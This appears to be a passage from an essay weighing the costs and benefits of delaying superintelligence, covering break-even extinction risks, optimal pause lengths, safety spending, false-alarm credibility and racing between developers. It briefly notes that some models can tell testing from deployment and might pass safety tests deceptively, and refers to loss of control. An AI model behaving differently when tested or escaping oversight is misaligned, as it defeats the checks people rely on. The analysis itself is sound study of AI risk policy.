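In Jones's second model, people face the extinction risk once, when they adopt AI, instead of every year. AI can also halve the death rate in this model, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk at which adopting AI still raises expected welfare. Its last two columns describe an extreme case in which AI immediately makes consumption unlimited.

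| How quickly people tire of extra wealth | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01, almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the bottom row, going from 10% growth to unlimited wealth raises the acceptable risk by less than one percentage point, while halving the death rate raises it by about 25 points. Jones explains that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". A person can die of cancer or in an AI catastrophe, and reducing one risk can offset an increase in the other.

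Bostrom's and Jones's high limits therefore both depend largely on the premise that AI would greatly lengthen people's lives. If it brought great wealth but little new medicine, a planner with γ of 2 or 3 would accept a risk of only about 2% to 5%. Anyone who justifies a 25% risk by economic growth alone has to assume that extra income loses value only slowly as people get richer.

In Jones's model, the effect of giving more weight to the future depends on whether AI reduces deaths. If it does not, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, much as Bostrom's earlier work on astronomical waste would suggest. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because rejecting AI denies longer lives to every later generation. This assumes that rejection is permanent, as in the go/no-go model. Jones acknowledges that safety work might lower the risk and that it may be best to wait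 until the risk can fall no further. These limits on acceptable risk apply only from that point on.

Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a more cautious result with a different model, in which AI takes over most decisions and may or may not share human goals. When the extinction risk can't be reduced to zero, a planner with realistic risk aversion often prefers not to build such AI at all. This result reverses only if they assume that welfare has no ceiling.

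### What it is worth spending to reduce the risk

A government can also pay to make AI safer without stopping it, and that spending has a break-even point too. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the value US agencies put on a life when they set safety rules, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

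Spending is also only worthwhile if it reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending equal to one year of GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Even with such weak returns, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which brings the risk down to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. If they count for as much as everyone now alive, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP a year.

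Spending nothing is best only when the first dollar fails to pay for itself. In Jones's approximation, it pays when

ξ × T × W > 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years of spending, and W is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. The main case gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. Some spending is therefore worthwhile even if the extinction risk is only a third as large, at about 0.33%. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

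Nobody knows how effective the spending would be, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of a life. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, typically because the risk was very low or the money did little to reduce it. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending about $100 billion, or a third of 1% of GDP.

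These estimates support spending on safety more firmly than they support any particular project. Jones only suggests possibilities in the slides, such as slowing down to do safety research or focusing on AI for narrow purposes like medicine. If such projects barely reduced the risk, the money would be better spent elsewhere, as it is in a third of the simulations.

### Whose preferences and whose consent

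In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström attacks Bostrom, who helped to found the study of humanity's long-term future, for counting only people alive today in his paper. Häggström thinks this narrow focus lets Bostrom promote haste while denying that he recommends it. Bostrom replies that this person-affecting view may be part of a better view and that its implications are worth working out, but that he does not endorse it as the whole truth. He adds that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on long-term problems such as nuclear waste, so the view is closer to how governments act than one that counts all possible future people equally.

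*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* makes a stronger case for the narrow focus by arguing that people can reliably predict only short-term consequences. Extinction is an obvious exception, since it would certainly leave no future generations. But the argument is more persuasive when applied to delay, because it is much harder to predict how much a particular delay would change the chance of extinction.

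Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures people's welfare and largely ignores what they want. He guesses, without citing a survey, that ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. If he is right, Bostrom's defenders could reply that people misunderstand their own interests, but this would be extreme paternalism when the supposed benefit comes with a high risk of killing them.

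Häggström finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission even when the operation is worth the risk. In his 2025 paper, Häggström accepts that this rule does not transfer easily to technology. Giving everyone on Earth a veto would block almost every large project, but without a veto some people bear risks they never agreed to. He therefore asks for democratic consent, and in the later essay he suggests requiring the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

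Bostrom has replied that weighing the consequences can inform a decision without settling who should make it. This is a fair defence of the analysis, but it doesn't answer Häggström's demand. A vote would have its own difficulties, because people who expect to die during a delay have not consented to it either, and a majority with decades left to live could outvote them. But launching superintelligence would expose people to a new danger created by others, while a delay would leave them with the risks they already had. Many people consider that difference important, and a calculation based on life expectancy leaves it out.

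### Whether anyone can know the probability

A break-even point is useful only if people can tell whether the risk is above or below it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people cannot tell this for the risk of human extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of earlier accidents, but there are no earlier cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids from physics and records of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop, so forecasters have only personal judgement to rely on.

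Estimates of the risk vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.12% or less. The two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds. The estimates predate most of the evidence about today's systems.

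Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' track records are not much help in judging their estimates of rare risks. They imagine a forecaster who is perfectly accurate except that she never gives a probability below 1%. She would overstate every risk smaller than that, but under one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that she was worse than a rival without this flaw.

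They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such numbers, since a democracy owes people a justification for limiting their freedom. They prefer policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting development would probably increase the danger. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

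Another reader raised a difficulty that better forecasts would not remove. To judge how much a measure would change the risk, policymakers need to know what would happen without it. For AI this is unclear, because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. In the formula, r may be even harder to estimate than p.

These are good reasons to distrust any single figure, but a decision may not require one. If a measure's break-even probability is 0.1%, both medians from the tournament are above it, so the experts' disagreement doesn't change the decision. If the break-even probability is 1%, the median AI expert would favour the measure and the median forecaster would oppose it. At 20%, both would oppose it. Unreliable probabilities therefore weaken the case for burdensome restrictions far more than the case for light precautions.

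The argument fails altogether at the very low thresholds that the impersonal view can produce. If a one-in-a-billion risk is enough to justify restraint, no evidence could show that AI was safe enough. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström thinks this deserves serious weight, but he will not call such a risk forbidden based on that calculation alone.

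Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI, while Häggström puts it on developers, who he thinks should demonstrate before deployment that the risk is small. When the evidence is this poor, whoever bears the burden will usually lose the argument. A government that lets developers proceed until someone proves the danger implicitly judges the probability of trouble to be below the break-even point, and one that halts them until they prove safety implicitly judges it to be above. The exception is a government that follows a rule that needs no probabilities.

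## How long a delay is worth its cost

A break-even probability is useful for deciding once and for all whether to proceed or hold back. Most supporters of restraint want to delay the launch rather than rule it out, so the decision is about when to launch. A longer delay gives researchers more time to make the launch safe, but it also exposes people for longer to everything else that could kill them.

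### When to stop waiting

Bostrom cites a minimalist model of this trade-off by Binder (2021), which compares the risk of the launch with a background hazard rate, m. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a bad event happens, given that it has not happened yet. On the person-affecting view, m is the ordinary death rate, because people who die during the delay miss whatever comes after it. On the impersonal view, m is the much smaller chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, wipes out humanity first.

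Suppose that a launch today would end in catastrophe with probability p₀, and that safety research reduces this risk at a steady rate k. After t years the risk is

p = p₀e^(−kt)

If k is 0.1, the risk falls by nearly 10% a year and halves every seven years. Suppose also that almost everything of value comes after a successful launch, so that people simply want the best chance of getting there. That chance is

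e^(−mt) × (1 − p)

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch then succeeds. For someone still alive, a little more waiting improves the chance of success at a rate of kp a year. It also costs m(1 − p) a year, because anyone who dies while waiting loses a 1 − p chance of success. As the risk falls, the gain shrinks and the cost grows. The best time to launch is when the two are equal, which happens when

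p = m/(m + k)

If the risk is already below this level, waiting only does harm. The rule sets a level of risk rather than a date, so people who repeat the calculation halfway through the wait will get the same launch date unless they have changed their minds about m or k.

Bostrom sets m at 2.5% a year, which gives people 40 more years on average. With an initial risk of 50%, the rule gives these results:

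| Safety progress (k) | Time for the risk to halve | Risk at which to launch | Best wait | Chance of living to see a successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 years | 71% | None | 50% |
| 0.03 | 23 years | 45% | 3 years | 50% |
| 0.1 | 7 years | 20% | 9 years | 64% |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 11% | 7.5 years | 74% |
| 1 | 8 months | 2.4% | 3 years | 90% |

Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch. In the top row, a year's wait would lower the risk by only half a percentage point, while 2.5% of the population would die. In the bottom row, researchers remove nearly all the risk within three years, so a longer wait would achieve little. The longest wait justified here at any rate of progress is a little over nine years, when k is about 0.08.

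These waits are probably too short, because 2.5% is well above the actual death rate. The 62 million deaths a year that Bostrom counts are about 0.8% of the world's population. A constant death rate has to be 2.5% to give people an average of 40 more years, but real death rates are low for the young and rise with age, so fewer people would die in the first decade than the model implies. At the actual rate and with k at 0.1, the rule gives a launch after nearly 20 years, at a risk of 7%. But the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged during the wait, so the best wait is between 9 and 20 years.

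An impersonal planner should wait much longer. If the hazard of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year and k is 0.1, the planner should launch once the risk falls to 1%, after 39 years. If progress is slower, with k at 0.01, the wait is about 170 years, whereas under the person-affecting rule, launch should be immediate. The two views therefore conflict most when safety research is slow. Even the 39-year wait would be bad for people now alive. With 2.5% of them dying each year, only 37% would live to see a successful launch, compared with 50% if it happened immediately.

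*How do AI timelines affect existential risk*, which takes the impersonal view, concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and tends to increase it otherwise. A high risk does favour waiting, but only if the risk falls during the delay. If nothing could reduce a 50% risk from AI, delay would only add the danger from other causes.

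The rule also suggests that governments may launch too early from the world's point of view. A government that thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed, for instance in a war, would launch at a risk of 9% when k is 0.1, while the impersonal planner would wait until the risk fell to 1%.

### What changes the best waiting time

Bostrom's basic timing model is almost the same, except that it also values the years people live before the launch. The risk at which to launch becomes (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k), where m₀ and m₁ are again the death rates before and after a successful launch. This hardly changes the answer. These are some of his results:

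| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The 31 years in the top row comes from his formula. The paper prints 14.3 years there, apparently by mistake, since that is also its figure for an 80% risk.

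Bostrom then adds considerations one at a time. The next table assumes a 50% initial risk, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | At once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life twice as good after a successful launch | At once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
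| Reluctance to gamble with one's lifespan | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting shrinks the value of the extra centuries from a successful launch but leaves an early death almost as bad as before, so people should be more careful about launching. The better life would be after the launch, the more people lose with each year of waiting. A better life can even reverse the effect of discounting, because impatient people want it to begin soon. In the third row, raising the discount rate from 3% to 5% shortens the wait from 6.7 years to 5.7.

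The prospect of a better life can shorten the wait only up to a point, because dying in a failed launch would deprive people of that life too. If the risk falls by 10% a year and the discount rate is 3%, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching at a risk above 34%. Starting from a 50% risk, people would still wait about three and a half years.

Bostrom says that such adjustments don't change the basic result. This is fair when safety progress is fast, since the last column of the table barely changes. It is much less true of the first column, where the advice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years, then back to launching immediately.

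Launching at the best time can still be very dangerous. Under all the assumptions in the table, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching at that time still carries a 21% chance of killing everyone. If the risk falls by 50% a year, the chance is about 4%.

One reader of Bostrom's paper tested how much these results depend on ignoring future generations. The reader reran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. On Bostrom's formulas, the extra time would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%, and people now alive could still expect about 1,000 more years of life, down from 1,120. The reader admits that the method is crude, but it shows that the case for short waits is weak because, around the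 best launch date, another few years of delay would take fairly little from existing people and can remove most of the danger to humanity.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The discussion so far has assumed that the risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks progress will be uneven, because researchers can study only weaker systems until they have one that is ready to launch. After that, they can test the system itself and use it to help with their research. He therefore assumes a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

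In his first scenario, the system already exists. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for another five years and 2% a year from then on. An initial risk of 50% would fall to 35% after the first stage, 26% after the second and 20% after the third.

The best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. In each case, the best time to launch is exactly when progress slows, so the recommended pause is only as reliable as the assumed length of each stage. Bostrom cites no data for these lengths.

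Bostrom also considers what happens if people can choose how quickly to build the system. Suppose it would normally take ten years, during which the risk would fall by 5% a year. If the initial risk is 20% or 50%, the best plan is to skip those ten years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch doesn't move back to the date when the system would normally have been ready until the initial risk reaches about 95%. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly, then pause before they deploy it widely. The pause is more useful at that point because a year of research achieves more once researchers have the system, while people die at the same rate before and after it exists.

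However, the fast plan means launching at a higher risk. With an initial risk of 50%, it launches at a risk of 26%, whereas taking the ten years and then pausing for 1.3 years would bring the risk down to 16%.

The model also assumes that a finished system does no harm until its launch. Yet Anthropic, as the first section noted, judges catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment more likely when its own staff use an AI model than when outsiders do. If that holds for more powerful systems, much of the danger begins before launch, and finishing a system early brings that danger forward. The pause might also be hard to carry out. Bostrom observes that the leading company is a few months ahead of its rivals, which might be long enough for the first burst of safety research, but not for a pause of 1.3 years unless rivals paused as well.

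The death rate could also change while people wait. AI that is nearly ready to launch might make the world more dangerous, for example by making biological weapons easier to produce. If this doubled the death rate, then at an initial risk of 20% the best pause in the first scenario would shrink from 1.3 years to less than 7 months. Better medicine would lengthen the best pause. If people could expect to live 1,400 years without superintelligence, the best pause at an initial risk of 50% would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to about 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5%.

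People could start waiting longer even before anti-ageing treatments arrived. Bostrom imagines them becoming confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. A 50-year delay would then expose them to less risk of death than ten years do now. Another reader objects that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence, although he says it could postpone the best launch date considerably. This is a real gap, because his main tables treat the chance as zero.

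### Letting tests decide the date

Nobody will know the exact risk when the system is ready, so Bostrom also models a developer who learns about it from tests. The developer initially considers the risk equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work has lowered the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

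In the first scenario, the first test comes after about two months. By then the developer's average estimate of the risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers it to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. The best launch date now depends on the results instead of being fixed in advance. The developer launches soon if the system keeps passing, and keeps working on it if it doesn't. The average wait is 1.7 years if the true initial risk is 5%, and 8.6 years if that risk is 95%.

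Tests can lead a developer to launch later or sooner. In the first scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In the second, where the third stage of safety work goes twice as fast, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. The developer is better off with tests in both scenarios, because it can launch sooner after good results and avoid some of the worst launches after bad ones. But the gains are small, at most 3.6% in the eight scenarios. Bostrom attributes this partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

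The assumption that dangerous systems usually fail the tests is more generous, since some models can already tell testing from deployment. If a dangerous system passed for that reason, a developer who followed the rule would launch it early. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

### Whose waiting time counts

The best waiting time also depends on a person's age. The 80-year-old from the previous section has 8 years left, and the 20-year-old has 60. If each faces a constant death rate, m is 12.5% a year for the older person and 1.7% for the younger. With k at 0.1 and an initial risk of 50%, the older person should want to launch at once, and the younger to wait more than 12 years.

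Bostrom claims that priority for the worst off favours speed. One might object that poor countries have younger populations, who can wait longer, but he replies that people there still have fewer years left on average.

The argument also depends on who counts as worst off. If the worst off are those who have lived the fewest years so far, the young get priority, which favours a longer wait. Bostrom rejects this measure with the example of a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will each die at age 30 without a treatment, when there is only one dose. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it.

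Bostrom prefers to compare the total length of people's lives. He suggests that in rich countries, people now aged about 80 have the shortest expected lives, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. Giving priority to those with the shortest lives therefore again favours a shorter delay, though Bostrom does not calculate how much shorter. He expects concern for relatives to make little difference overall, since grandparents might wait for their grandchildren's sake and young people might hurry for their parents' sake.

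### Pauses when the benefit is economic growth

In Jones's first model, where the benefit of AI is faster growth, the planner cannot pause to make the system safer before running it, and the economy stops growing whenever the system is off. Houlden (2024) changes both assumptions in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*.

If the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, the planner is more cautious, because switching the system off no longer means stagnation. In the case with the largest change, the optimal running time falls from 37 years to 15. In another case, a planner who would have run the system for a while no longer switches it on at all. The 2% growth matters less when AI would make the economy grow very fast, because people that rich gain little from a further 2% a year.

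Houlden then considers a six-month pause before deployment. The AI would bring 30% annual growth and a 1% annual extinction risk, which safety work during the pause would cut to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases, the pause lowers expected welfare because the benefits of growth arrive later. It raises welfare only if extra consumption loses its value slowly as people get richer, and either the planner discounts the future lightly or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. The gains reach 3.27% of the value of the future, while the losses are around 0.4%.

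If the planner can choose the length of the pause, the best choice in the original results is no pause in many cases, but a long one in some others. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and declines at a rate of 10% during the pause, it falls to 0.6% after 5 years and 0.27% after 13. According to the original analysis, a pause is worthwhile only if safety progress is quite fast and either extra wealth keeps its value or the discount rate is low.

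That condition turned out to be unreliable. On 14 August 2025, Houlden added a correction explaining that the code used to find the best pause had found local optima instead of global ones, meaning answers that were better than similar answers but not necessarily the best overall. Such a search can return no pause as the best option because a short pause is worse than none, even when a long one would be better. With the corrected code, pausing is best for some additional values of the model's parameters, though the post still contains the original table. The six-month results could mislead in the same way, since a pause of several years might be worthwhile even if a six-month pause is not.

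### Whether a pause speeds up or slows down safety

The models give different answers mainly because they use different rates of safety progress, none of them estimated from data. Bostrom's tables range from no progress to a 99% fall in risk each year, while Houlden uses 10% and 20%. Two people who both put the risk of launching today at 50% can therefore reach opposite conclusions. On the person-affecting view, with m at 2.5%, someone who thinks the rate of progress, k, is 0.01 should launch now, and someone who thinks it is 0.1 should wait nine years.

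They may also disagree about how a pause would affect k. Opponents of an early pause can argue, as Anthropic warned in 2023, that it would deprive researchers of the stronger systems they need to study. In Bostrom's stages, too, a pause that starts before the system exists gains only the 5% or 10% a year he assumes for that period, while one that starts just after gains 70% a year at first. If a pause reduced k from 0.1 to 0.02, the nine-year wait would no longer be worthwhile for people now alive.

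Supporters can answer that delaying a launch is different from pausing development. If developers keep making the system more capable while they wait, it may become more dangerous faster than researchers can make it safer. Suppose that research on its own would give a k of 0.1, but growing capability adds risk at a rate of 0.12. The net k is then −0.02, and each year of waiting makes the launch more dangerous. Pausing development would stop capability from growing and, if research continued at the same pace, bring k back to 0.1. It might also move money and researchers from capability to safety.

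On the impersonal view, a pause can slow safety research considerably and still be worthwhile. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and k at only 0.02, the planner would wait about 118 years, until the risk had fallen below 5%. To persuade this planner to launch soon, critics have to show that a pause would stop safety progress almost completely or create serious dangers of its own.

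## Lost credibility and ground ceded to rivals

The timing models include what people lose while AI is delayed, but a false alarm can also do harm after it ends. People may pay less attention to the next warning, and a rival may have overtaken a developer or country that held back.

### How a reasonable warning loses credibility

A warning can be justified even if the danger never materializes. If restraint is worthwhile at any risk above 1% and the true risk is 2%, people should hold back, even though in 98 cases out of 100 there would have been nothing to prevent. The lower the risk needed to justify restraint, the more false alarms a sensible policy produces.

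Most people cannot check a warner's reasoning, so they judge by results. Suppose, with invented figures, that they think a warner is equally likely to be careful or alarmist, and that 50% of a careful warner's warnings come true but only 5% of an alarmist's. After a first warning, they would put the chance of disaster at 27.5%. If nothing happens, they would think the warner more likely to be an alarmist, and would put the chance after a second warning at just over 20%. If that warning also proves false, they would put the chance after a third at 15%. Someone who acts on risks of 20% or more would heed the first two warnings and ignore the third, even if the warner was careful but unlucky.

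People who warn of a danger can also lose credibility when restraint works. If developers delay a system, then find and fix a dangerous fault, outsiders may see only a warning and no disaster.

This loss belongs in F, the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as a delay, so the break-even probability is about 1%. Suppose also that a false alarm makes governments 5 percentage points less likely to heed a later warning, and that heeding one would have a 20% chance of averting a catastrophe. The expected loss is then 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1, as much as the delay. Including it doubles F and raises the break-even probability to about 2%.

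### Evidence from tornado warnings

The size of that 5-point drop is a guess for AI, but researchers have looked for the same effect in tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms in the United States. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings with no tornado). They controlled for factors such as the tornado's strength and how early the warning came. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher. They also estimated that a fall in the national ratio over the period had reduced deaths by 4–11%.

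A later survey found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states and matched their postcodes to five years of local warnings. On average, people thought 39% of warnings were false alarms, but the actual figure in their counties was nearly 90%. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say they had taken shelter or other protective action. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, though 38% said they would second-guess it.

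This evidence against the effect is weaker than it looks. Lim and colleagues relied on people's own reports of their behavior, while Simmons and Sutter used deaths and injuries. About 30% of Lim and colleagues' respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false, and most of the others lived in counties with high false-alarm ratios, so there was little variation to compare. Trainor et al. (2015) surveyed 804 people across the country and also found that they could not judge their county's ratio, but those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. People may therefore respond to false alarms without knowing how common they are.

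*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that tornadoes that arrived without warning also lowered trust in the weather service and people's willingness to respond to future warnings. An agency that warned less often to protect its reputation could lose it anyway, which matters when choosing how sensitive an alarm should be.

The tornado studies are compatible with a moderate effect, in which false alarms lead to some deaths but most people keep listening. The effect could be larger for AI. A pause in AI development is a much bigger sacrifice than sheltering for a false alarm, which takes a family an hour at most. Everyone also knows that tornadoes are real, while nobody has seen an AI catastrophe.

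A mistaken prediction about one effect of AI can also discredit warnings about another. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) argues against "AI doomerism" by citing computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's failed forecast about AI's effect on radiologists' jobs. A failed forecast about employment is poor evidence about the risk of losing control of AI, but readers who know Hinton mainly for his warnings may not separate the two issues.

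### GPT-2 and the 2023 letter

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. It withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers from Brown University had released their own copy.

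Many AI researchers accused OpenAI of hype when it staged the release of GPT-2, and sceptics still bring the episode up when a company says that a model is dangerous. Yet OpenAI had claimed little. It presented the staged release as an experiment and admitted that it was unsure whether the decision was right. GPT-2 was too weak to do much harm, but later models did make convincing fake text easy to produce. OpenAI's warning came early, which can damage credibility nearly as much as being wrong.

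The second case is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The leading laboratories did not pause, and no catastrophe followed.

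Unlike OpenAI in 2019, the laboratories did not hold back, so the letter delayed nothing and was not a false alarm in the sense of the two-by-two table. It could still damage the signatories' credibility, although it asked for time to develop shared safety rules and did not predict a catastrophe within six months. More than three years without a catastrophe is strong evidence against the view that disaster was almost certain by now, but very weak evidence against the view that it had a 5% chance. Someone who put the chance at 5% expected no catastrophe in that time with 95% probability, and someone who put it at 0.1% expected none with 99.9% probability, so the outcome hardly favours either view.

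### What good forecasts of capability prove

People often dismissed such warnings because they thought AI was overhyped. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, anyone who expected what these leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

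The misses were largest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

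Short-range forecasts were more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Todd notes that most forecasters were also right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than his title: people often underestimated AI's future capabilities, especially more than a year ahead, but not its effect on the economy.

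This record counts against anyone who rejected the 2019 and 2023 warnings on the grounds that powerful AI was decades away. It is much weaker evidence for the claim that powerful AI will be catastrophic. Todd's forecasts concern only capability, and a capable system leads to catastrophe only if it is misaligned and people fail to catch the problem in time.

Rapid progress can count against a warning. Someone who predicted in 2023 that any system able to solve a Millennium Prize problem would escape human control has now been wrong about the loss of control, while a prediction that such systems would be harder to oversee has held up better, given the UK AISI findings on monitoring. Specific predictions like these are better evidence of how likely alignment is to be hard than a general reputation for foresight or false alarms. Fast progress mainly leaves developers less time to find out whether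 alignment is hard.

### When one developer's restraint reduces the risk

A developer that holds back always reduces the harm from its own systems. If a company withholds a model that would have broken into other people's networks, it prevents those break-ins, and no rival's model carries them out instead. Loss of control may be different, because it could depend on the most advanced system anywhere. In that case, if the leading developer stops, the world gains only the time the next one needs to catch up.

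That time may not be worth much. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, a launch today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and safety research reduces the risk at the rate of k = 0.1 used in the last section. Seven more months of research would lower the risk from 20% to 18.9%. But if the rival is less careful and its launch today would carry a 21.2% risk, those seven months would lower its risk only to 20%, and the leader's restraint would change who leads without reducing the risk. If a developer in third place stops, the world gains no time, although the leaders may feel less pressure.

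A leading company's restraint achieves more if rivals copy it, if they had been relying on the leader's methods, or if a government imposes the same limits on all of them. A pause can therefore achieve a great deal if every company joins, even grudgingly, but can be useless if only one does, however sincere it is.

Anthropic's stated reason for working at the frontier depends on what rivals would do. In the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, the company describes its position as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

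One objection to the bet is that another strong competitor makes everyone hurry, so powerful AI comes sooner. The bet can still be worthwhile if the company makes the eventual launch safe enough to compensate. On the figures above, a developer whose presence brings the launch forward by seven months has to make it about 6% less risky, for instance by lowering the risk from 20% to 18.9%. That seems achievable, but nobody can observe how fast or how carefully the industry would have moved without Anthropic, and the company has a commercial interest in believing that its presence helps.

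### How far rivals go when they can watch each other

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote these remarks and use a mathematical model to ask why firms that all want to slow down might fail to.

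Their model has two firms, each improving its technology at a steady pace until it stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk of this depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. A firm wants to continue as long as the percentage gain in its profits from another step exceeds the added chance of disaster.

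If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends somewhere between two limits. The lower limit is how far a firm would go with no serious rival. The upper limit is the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed its rival was about to stop. By then, each firm knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too. In one of the paper's examples, where firms compete by lowering their production costs, the upper limit is only 15% above the lower. In another, where they compete for shares of a prize, the paper's formulas put the upper limit at nearly twice the lower for some values. The damage rivalry does depends heavily on how much a firm gains from being ahead.

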